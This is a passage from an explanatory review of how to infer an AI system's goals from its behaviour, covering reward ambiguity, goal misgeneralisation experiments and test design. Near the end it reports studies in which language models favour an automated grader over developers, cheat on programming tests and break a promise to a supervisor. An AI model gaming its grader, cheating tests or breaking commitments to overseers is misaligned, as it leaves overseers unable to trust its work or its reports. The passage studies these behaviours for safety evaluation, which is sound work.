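The same reward function can therefore lead to three kinds of behaviour. An agent that sticks to its original plan buys the membership and exercises. An agent that replans at every step without foreseeing its own change of mind buys the membership and goes home. An agent that foresees the change goes home without buying the membership, so it behaves just like an agent that gets no benefit from exercise.

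*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a general argument that an agent's behaviour alone does not determine its reward function. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p is the method that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). Even if the observer knows π exactly in every state, any reward function is compatible with it, because some planner turns that function into π. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, since the unknown planner may behave differently in each.

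For the delivery company's planner, compatible pairs include the following:

- It minimises time and is good at it.
- It has no goal and simply follows a fixed rule that produces these routes.
- Its only goal is to take whatever route it does take, and it succeeds every time.
- It tries to waste time and is so bad at it that it always finds the fastest route.

The last of these comes from the first by reversing both parts, which Armstrong and Mindermann write as (−p, −R).

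Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not justify rejecting the odd explanations, though most people would consider them needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program that outputs any compatible pair (p, R) can output π with one short extra step, applying p to R. A few more short steps turn π into the fixed-rule pair or the pair whose goal is its own behaviour, so both are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Negating p and R also takes only a short step, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

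Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person's goals and biases is considerably more complex than the simplest pair. Such an account would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point to disagreement about what counts as rational and to the long failure to find a simple theory of it. They describe these arguments as mostly qualitative. In a short talk, Armstrong adds that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to treat people as fully rational, which would mean that every decision anyone ever made was the best one possible.

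Critics reply that if human behaviour really does result from goals and biases, a description of those goals and biases may be the most compact way to generate it, even if that description is long. They add that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody accepts. A physicist could also describe the history of the universe as a set of empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, or could put two cancelling minus signs into any theory.

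The defence is that physicists need only predict events, whereas splitting a policy into a goal and a method is a further step that no one can check by prediction. This is not fully convincing, since physicists also separate laws from initial conditions to work out what would have happened if things had been different. But the critics have not shown that the reasonable account of human behaviour is the simplest, so the conjecture remains open.

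The conjecture is less convincing for a narrow system. A route planner has no long list of human biases, and "search for the fastest route" may be the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour in every city. But the fixed-rule explanation could contain that same program and be only a few symbols longer, so simplicity would be a weak reason to prefer the natural explanation.

The choice between pairs of search method and reward function that produce the same behaviour often makes no practical difference. Suppose one route planner has a reward function that favours short journeys and a search that picks the highest-scoring route. It will take the same routes on every possible journey as a planner whose reward function favours long journeys but whose search picks the lowest-scoring route. The difference would matter if the company kept the reward function and replaced the search method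 with a competent one, because the second planner would then start to choose slow routes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observing behaviour alone cannot supply these, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with a few minimal assumptions, enough data will settle the rest. People who build a narrow system may already know how its search works, which is evidence about p from outside its behaviour.

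### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues use the term ambiguity tolerance for their condition under which ambiguity is harmless. If f is the source of data and g is what the evaluator wants to compute from the reward function, the condition is

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For example, g might be the set of all optimal policies, or a ranking of every policy from best to worst. The table gives Skalse and Abate's results for both, assuming that the evaluator has the right behavioural model and that the environment stays the same.

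| Observed system | Identifies all optimal policies? | Identifies the ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal, takes every best action | Yes | No, except in special cases |
| Optimal, always breaks ties in the same way | Not in general | Not in general |

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another. It aims to find a reward function that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one, rather than to recover the true one exactly. Even this approximate goal can be impossible if the learner observes only one fixed pair of policies.

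How much ambiguity an evaluator can tolerate also depends on whether they will use the reward function with the same planning method. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of agents like the one with the gym membership generally does not determine what an agent with the same reward function but ordinary exponential discounting would do.

As long as the delivery company's vans keep meeting conditions like those of the 200 journeys, the company can use any reward function that favours the main road. However, the planner's perfect record isn't enough to rank all three routes. If the city closes the main road, the vans will take the second-best route, which is the ring road if the planner minimises time and the side streets if it minimises distance or fuel.

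## Do more varied environments reveal the goal of a narrow system?

Closing a main road changes a route planner's environment but not its goal, so the route it takes next is new evidence about that goal. Researchers have proved that behaviour in several environments can identify a reward function when behaviour in one cannot. Their proofs assume that the system remains competent in every environment, but narrow systems often don't.

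### Recovering a reward function from several environments

A reward function stays ambiguous, apart from the harmless choice of units and zero point, only while other candidates predict the same behaviour in every environment tried so far. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent in a small maze that always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent would behave the same way whether or not square y carried a smaller reward. The experimenter can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If the agent then goes to y, y carries a reward, and the distances indicate roughly how it compares with the reward at x.

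The paper's strongest result is for an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. The procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states. In each pair, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
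2. In every other state, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches, working on all the states at once.

The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

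This method needs no noise, so it could work on a deterministic system. The delivery company could give its planner an invented map, even though it couldn't offer the planner a gamble. But the agent must act optimally in every environment, its reward must depend only on the state it is in, and the experimenter must see what it would do in every state.

The paper also simulated a weaker experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best inference method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. After 25 randomly generated mazes, the largest error fell to about 0.97, and choosing each maze based on earlier results reduced it further.

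If a system's choices are noisy in a known way, two environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied, and so take every action with some probability. In one environment, every reward function f that fits the agent's policy π has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

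where λ is the size of the bonus, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and γ is the discount factor. The function v gives the value of being in each state, and any choice of v fits the behaviour equally well. With ten junctions and three roads at each, there are 30 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 20 independent probabilities. The other ten degrees of freedom are the ten values of v.

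A second environment gives another equation for the same reward function f. The two equations determine f up to an added constant if the environments are what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of potential shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward function.

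In the example with ten junctions, the condition involves 30 equations in 20 unknowns, so two environments that differ in many places will usually meet it. Redirecting a single road is not enough, because any potential that is equal at the road's old and new destinations changes the rewards identically in both environments and remains undetectable. Cao and colleagues also warn that the answer may be unstable if the environments only just meet the condition, because testers must estimate the agent's probabilities from finite data.

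The theorem does not cover a planner that always returns the same route. Such a planner gives the other routes a probability of zero, so log π has no finite value for those routes.

Both results also require the reward function to stay the same across environments. If the company assigned a fixed reward to each road, a time-minimising planner would seem to change its goal whenever traffic slowed. The company would instead have to define rewards in terms of minutes, kilometres and litres.

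### Using an inferred reward function in new conditions

Evaluators often have data from one environment and want to predict behaviour in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that such predictions can fail completely, even when the two environments have the same states and actions. S′-redistribution causes this failure.

In the earlier example, clear traffic (a reward of −10) and a jam (−20) were equally likely on the main road. Rewards of 50 for clear traffic and −80 for a jam have the same average, −15, so they predict the same behaviour. If the city then improves the junction and traffic is clear 90% of the time, the true average becomes −11, while the other reward function gives 37. Other pairs of rewards that averaged −15 before the change could give any new average.

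By the theorem, this holds for every action whose results have changed. The theorem applies to any data, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour, that depend on rewards only through each action's expected return. Deterministic environments have the same problem. If the main road was always clear during testing, the data place no limit on the reward for a jam.

The positive results above avoid this problem by assuming that reward depends only on the state, or only on the state and action. Evaluators could also dismiss a reward of 50 for clear traffic as implausible. The theorem shows that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, not that a sensible method would choose it. Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest collecting data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

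### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Knowing a system's goal isn't always enough to predict its behaviour, because its choices also depend on what it has learned about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the goal and that the system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will serve that goal best. It also assumes "grounding", meaning that the internal model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

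In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, but the data do not record each patient's type. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients naturally have level 1. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that sets blood pressure to level 1. The table shows each treatment's success rate under two internal models that fit the original data exactly.

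| Situation | A succeeds | B succeeds | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data (both models) | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

In both models, A works for half of the patients who naturally have level 1 and B works for all of them. The models differ on the other 60% of patients, whom nobody has observed at that level, so an observer cannot tell which treatment the AI would choose once patients take the second drug.

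An observer can rule out a decision if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. In this example, the observer can rule out A if

p·y_B > p·y_A + (1 − p)

where p is the share of patients who naturally have level 1, and y_A and y_B are the success rates among them. The left side assumes that B fails for everyone else, and the right side assumes that A succeeds for everyone else. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out A. With the same success rates, p would have to be more than two thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove that this type of condition is exact: whenever it fails for every alternative, some internal model that fits the data makes the decision optimal.

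Watching the system in more environments narrows the range of possible models. But if the AI learns that blood pressure will work differently but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

These calculations require data on what happens after every decision. Bellot and colleagues therefore exclude fully deterministic policies from the data, which they consider reasonable if the system explores before settling on a course of action. The route planner's record lacks the required data because it contains only main-road journeys. The company could collect the missing data by sending drivers along the other routes, but it would also have to assume that the planner's model predicts those results correctly.

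*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that these bounds take the goal as given, whereas a system may have learned a goal that matched its training objective only during training. Bellot and colleagues consider a mild version of this problem. With the second drug, B's success rate minus A's could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, depending on the AI's internal model. If the AI has its own measure of health, which also indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two measures, the range is −1 to 1, so the data give no indication of which treatment the AI would prefer.

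Testers can learn much more about a system's beliefs if they can tell it what to achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a deterministic agent that accepts many different goals and achieves them almost as often as the best possible agent would. Suppose testers want to estimate the probability, implied by the agent's policy, that a certain action will open a door. They ask the agent to try the action many times and let it choose whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. Each option requires a different first move, so that move shows which one the agent is attempting. Testers can then estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches from one option to the other.

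If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the estimate differs from the true probability P by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.075. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent need not reveal anything about these probabilities if it is concerned only with the next step. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the positive result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see their whole environment.

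These theorems are about beliefs, not goals. The testers give the agent a goal and infer its model of the world, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a given model of the world. The testers' method works even if the agent varies little across repeated runs, because they learn from how its choice changes with its instructions. But the method is of little use for the route planner, which accepts only one kind of instruction.

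### A different goal, or no working goal?

A narrow system may malfunction in an environment very different from those it was trained on. Suppose the delivery company tests its planner on a map of an island city, where some routes include a ferry. If the planner returns a long detour, it may be saving fuel, or it may be unable to process ferries. The second possibility makes it harder to use the test to distinguish between rival goals, because the detour may not result from any goal.

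In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) propose a way to tell these cases apart. They compare the explanation that a system is pursuing one of a set of possible goals with the explanation that it is a "device" following a fixed rule from observations to actions. For each explanation, they average the probability of the system's path over all the goals or rules in the set. If the system earns little reward but the goal explanation fits its path better, they call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system has kept its skills but is pursuing the wrong goal.

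They tried the method on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths they had scripted. The second and third columns show how improbable each explanation makes the path, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Scripted path | Pursuing a goal | Following a fixed rule | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
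| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Finds the target after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified all four correctly, but the result depends on which goals and rules the researchers include. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible set of goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

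A loss of competence can also produce consistent behaviour that looks like pursuit of a goal in a path-based test, as with the planner whose old map omits the ring road. The company could check by giving the planner a journey on which the ring road is both faster and shorter. If it still avoids the ring road, its goal is probably not the reason.

### Agents that kept their skills but missed the target

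In their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained small neural networks to play simple video games. Each network was a narrow system, and the researchers knew exactly what reward it was trained on.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid the obstacles, so it had not stopped working. The training levels varied in layout, but they never separated the coin from the right-hand end.

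The agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and went through it every time. This result favours "move right" over "reach the wall", but it doesn't show whether moving right is a goal or a habit, and the researchers did not apply their test for fixed rules to this game.

The training method also used a second network, called the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The critic and the part of the system that chose actions had therefore learned different things, neither of which was to seek the coin.

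The agent also missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible to it, which might suggest a weak preference for the coin. However, *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, found an advantage of 3.63% for a similar agent and suggested that the agent might just be better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues then trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on the line's location. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

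The second maze shows that this agent relied more on colour than on shape. Calling its choice a mistake also requires knowing that the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things. The training reward did not distinguish between these goals, because the only target was a yellow line.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed up this experiment in a 5 × 5 maze without dead ends, to remove other differences between the two objects. It plotted agents' preferences against their capabilities, and noted that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Reaching an object is therefore weak evidence of a goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the comparison to agents trained to seek one object, or first one and then another. It measured how often they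 chose each object when two were present, to try to predict such choices from an agent's training history.

In the last experiment, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

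This result suggests that the agent had come to seek keys, which were originally only a means to reward. But the agent also failed to distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one, which suggests a competence problem. It may have had no goal beyond moving towards anything that looked like a key.

### How much variety is enough?

A small amount of the right variety in training can greatly change an agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent was much more likely to seek the coin in tests. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original result, then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. That agent found coins anywhere in a level. In the first maze, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across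 quite a large area.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct an agent that has learned a substitute goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could do as well as possible at a substitute goal and still do badly at the intended one. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops when the agent is within 2% of the best possible score. An agent that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses at most 1%, so training may stop without correcting it.

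Experiments in three grid games tested this by varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table shows roughly what share was needed for agents to reliably pursue the intended target under ordinary training.

| Game | Intended target | Substitute | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese | Top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese | Dish | 1% |
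| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 10% |

When exceptions made up a smaller share of the training data, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the substitute goal when it required different actions from the intended one. The share needed to prevent this varies enough between games that evaluators cannot assume a few exceptions were sufficient.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how training selects levels. Their methods estimate an agent's regret on each level, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score, and train it more on levels with high regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more training on those levels. In the corner game, every version of this approach worked when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The most advanced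 version worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, but it relied on a program that calculated the exact best possible score.

Without that program, one version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests because it estimated regret poorly. Selecting levels by regret can help only if some of the original levels, or the program's changed versions of them, separate the two goals. The reward must also remain correct on those levels.

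The researchers also tested individual agents trained on the corner game, running each one on 122 versions of a single maze with the cheese in a different place each time. Some agents found the cheese in only some of those places, and agents that had trained on more distinguishing levels generally found it in more of them. Neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes an agent that succeeds in only some places. Evaluators who tried only one new position could have credited such an agent with either goal, depending on where they put the cheese.

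## Which tests would tell rival goals apart?

An evaluator who can run only a few tests, such as placing the cheese in a few different positions, needs a way to compare possible tests in advance. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that in 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed comparing experiments by how much information each is likely to provide.

### Expected information

For a test of a system's goal, the expected information is

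I(G; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | G)

where G is the goal and Y is the result of the test. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

H(Y) is the evaluator's uncertainty about the result before the test. H(Y | G) is the average uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator knew the goal, because the system itself is unpredictable. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the goal, and it equals how much the evaluator should expect to learn about the goal from the result.

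Suppose the delivery company has four equally likely hypotheses, that the planner minimises time, distance or fuel, or that it copies past drivers. The company then has 2 bits to learn. On each of the 200 journeys, all four hypotheses predict the main road, so H(Y) and H(Y | G) are both zero and the journey yields 0 bits. If the planner takes a wrong route 2% of the time whatever its goal, both terms rise to 0.14 and their difference is still zero.

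Now suppose the company finds two other journeys, each with two possible routes.

| Journey | Route | Distance | Time | Fuel | Choice of past drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | Main road | 6 km | 24 min | 0.9 litres | Nearly always |
| Heavy traffic | Ring road | 9 km | 15 min | 0.8 litres | Seldom |
| Hill | Main road | 6 km | 12 min | 0.5 litres | Nearly always |
| Hill | Hill road | 5 km | 10 min | 0.7 litres | Seldom |

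The four goals predict four different pairs of choices:

| Goal | Heavy-traffic journey | Hill journey |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise time | Ring road | Hill road |
| Minimise distance | Main road | Hill road |
| Minimise fuel | Ring road | Main road |
| Copy past drivers | Main road | Main road |

Each journey divides the four goals into two pairs, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If the planner makes no errors, H(Y | G) is zero and each journey yields 1 bit. The heavy-traffic journey leaves two possible goals and the hill journey separates them, so together the journeys yield 2 bits, which is enough to identify the planner's goal.

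With a 2% error rate, H(Y) is still 1 bit but H(Y | G) is 0.14 bits, so each journey gives about 0.86 bits. The two results together identify the right goal with probability 0.98², or about 96%.

A journey that splits the goals unevenly yields less information. If slower traffic changed only the travel times, only a time-minimiser would leave the main road, and an error-free planner's choice would yield 0.81 bits. A single journey with four routes, each the best under a different goal, would yield all 2 bits.

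### When steady behaviour helps

If a system has low variance across repeated runs, its H(Y | G) is close to zero. This helps on a discriminating test, where rival goals predict different behaviour, because nearly all of H(Y) is then information about the goal. If the planner took the wrong route 20% of the time instead of 2%, the heavy-traffic journey would yield only 0.28 bits. Low variance is a problem only when the tests do not separate the goals, because H(Y) is then close to zero as well.

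This is consistent with the earlier result that a Boltzmann-rational planner, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, reveals more than a perfect one. Noise raises both terms of the formula, and H(Y) rises more than H(Y | G) if the mistakes depend on the goal. The three noisy planners in the earlier example all took the main road on 80% of runs but differed in how often they took each of the other routes. If their three goals are equally likely, one run of that journey yields about 0.08 bits, compared with none from planners that always take the main road. The noisy planners would also yield none if each mistake were equally likely under every goal.

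Noise can therefore help an evaluator who has only a poor test, but a better test helps much more. Even with a 2% error rate, the heavy-traffic journey yields over ten times as much evidence per run.

Chan and colleagues prove an extreme version of the result about noise. In their example, a system chooses between two actions, and the same action is better under every candidate reward function. A perfect optimiser always chooses that action, so its policy contains no information about which function is the true one. A Boltzmann-rational policy can identify the true function completely, because each function leads to a different probability of choosing the better action. An evaluator would need many runs to measure that probability, since a single choice between two actions yields at most 1 bit.

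An evaluator can measure the strength of a steady system's preference by varying a trade-off until the system's choice changes. Noise would only blur the switching point. Suppose the planner minimises minutes + w × kilometres, where w is unknown. On the original journey, the main road is 6 km and takes 12 minutes, while the ring road is 9 km and takes 15. If the testers add a delay of d minutes to the main road, the planner switches to the ring road when d exceeds 3 + 3w. A switch at 9 minutes means that w = 2, so the planner gives one kilometre the same weight as two minutes.

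### Choosing each test in light of the last

Adaptive testing uses each result to choose the next test. Suppose the testers think the planner could switch at any of 64 delays, all equally likely. They can find the right delay in six journeys by starting in the middle and halving the range after each result, but they would need 63 if they had to choose all the journeys in advance.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the standard procedure in item response theory:

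1. Start with a provisional estimate of the system's ability.
2. Give it the item with the most Fisher information at that estimate.
3. Update the estimate using the answer.
4. Repeat until the standard error falls below a chosen threshold.

The best test items depend on the system being tested. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that the most informative items for a language model were very easy ones at the start of its training and very difficult ones at the end.

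Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items ranked models almost as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. But random selection did about as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench, and it needed fewer items than adaptive selection to reach a correlation of 0.9 on SafetyBench.

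These savings apply to ranking models on a trait the testers have already chosen to measure. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) adds that a system's pass rate on adaptively chosen items may differ from its rate on the full benchmark, because the method selects informative items rather than representative ones.

Bayesian experimental design extends the same idea to almost any unknown quantity, including a goal:

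1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability.
2. For each available test, work out how likely each result is under each goal, and calculate the expected information.
3. Run the test with the highest value.
4. Multiply each goal's probability by the probability it gave to the observed result, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.
5. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities.

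The table shows how the company's probabilities change if the planner has a 2% error rate and takes the ring road in heavy traffic, then the hill road.

| Goal | Before testing | After the heavy-traffic journey | After the hill journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise time | 25% | 49% | 96.04% |
| Minimise distance | 25% | 1% | 1.96% |
| Minimise fuel | 25% | 49% | 1.96% |
| Copy past drivers | 25% | 1% | 0.04% |

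After the first result, the hill journey is still expected to yield 0.86 bits of information. Repeating the heavy-traffic journey would yield only about 0.10 bits, or none if the planner always repeats its mistakes.

The calculation is easy with four goals and two routes, but it can be very slow with many possible goals and results. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) also points out that picking the best next test each time does not always produce the best sequence, because one test can affect how much later tests reveal. Newer methods address both problems by training a neural network in advance to choose the whole sequence.

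### Checking for one particular goal

The company may need to know only whether its planner will do what the company wants, not exactly what the planner's goal is. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study this easier problem in *Value Alignment Verification*. They look for a short "driver's test" that any system can take but only systems aligned with the tester's reward function will pass. They call a system aligned if its policy is optimal under that function.

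They prove that a finite test is enough under two main assumptions. The system must be rational, meaning that it only ever takes actions that are optimal under some reward function of its own. Its reward function must also be a weighted sum of features that the tester knows and uses too:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here the φs are features of a state, such as minutes or kilometres, and the ws are the system's unknown weights. Whenever the tester's reward function makes one action better than another, an aligned system's weights must satisfy an inequality. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, so is the number of inequalities, many of them redundant.

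Suppose the company always wants the fastest route, and the planner minimises minutes + w × kilometres. If the planner takes a detour that saves one minute and adds 5 km, w must be below 0.2. The company does not need to test a detour that saves three minutes and adds 5 km, because the planner would take that one whenever w is below 0.6.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot on a small island, where the tester's reward function gives 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. To verify any robot that meets the assumptions, the tester only needs to ask whether it prefers going to the goal over crossing more land, and whether it prefers land to water.

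The questions require the robot to compare whole paths. Brown and colleagues prove that if testers can only watch individual actions, and know nothing else about the system, no finite number of observations can verify alignment with certainty. For example, a planner that takes a wrong route on 1% of runs has a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a mistake. Low variance helps here too, because testers who know that a system is deterministic can learn its whole policy from one observation in each state, though they would have to test every state.

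The tester can do more by designing the test environments. Brown and colleagues describe a test with only two environments that works even if the reward function is not a weighted sum of known features. In almost every state, the system can either stay or take a gamble between the tester's best and worst states. Suppose the tester values a state at 0.6, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. In one environment, the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, so an aligned system should stay. In the other, the chance is 65%, so it should gamble. A system that chooses correctly in both environments in every state must have nearly the same reward function as the tester, after rescaling.

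This takes far fewer environments than learning an unknown reward function, which took 21 in the earlier example with 100 states, but the requirements for the system and the tester are the same.

Brown and colleagues consider their biggest assumption to be that the tester and the system use the same features. If a planner also avoids traffic lights, and the company's list of features contains only minutes and kilometres, the guarantee for the shorter test no longer holds. The tester also needs a good description of their own reward function. In a driving simulator, tests based on a simulated person's preferences reached up to 100% accuracy, while a small pilot with real people's preferences reached 72%.

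### A test built to separate two motives

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to separate two motives in language models. A model whose outputs are scored by an automated grader during training may learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both motives lead to the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

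Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the preferences of different parties. The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model might have copied that behaviour.

Changing one of a model's beliefs was not enough to tell rival goals apart. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may be trying to please users and have inferred that they like the style too. In early experiments of this kind, researchers could not recover the motives of models they had trained to please a known party.

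They therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and another party, such as users, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference

rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f

A positive difference means the model follows the grader. A general bias towards style f would raise both rates and largely cancel out in the difference.

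For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds. This matters for low-variance systems because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 98% to 98.7% both multiply the odds by about 1.5.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

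The method also worked on two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On short tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

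In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. The experiment does not show why the model follows the grader. It may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

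A small difference is harder to interpret than a large one. The model may not care about the grader, or it may have failed to apply its new beliefs to the task. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Differences between the invented documents could favour one party, but they would not explain the change between early and late versions of o3, because the researchers used the same method on both.

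### Systems that do not read text

Højmark and colleagues note that their approach would work with any method that changes what a system takes to be true without changing its goal, not only with documents.

To test whether a route planner minimises time or distance, testers can alter its map. In one version of a journey, the ring road is faster but longer than the main road. In the other, the testers swap the two roads' figures, so the ring road is slower but shorter. They then subtract the share of ring-road choices in the second version from the share in the first. An error-free time-minimiser scores +100 percentage points and an error-free distance-minimiser scores −100. A planner that always avoids ring roads, whether from habit or because of a fault, scores 0.

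The equivalent for a game-playing agent is to move objects around, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the cheese. In both cases, the altered inputs must stay within the range the system can handle.

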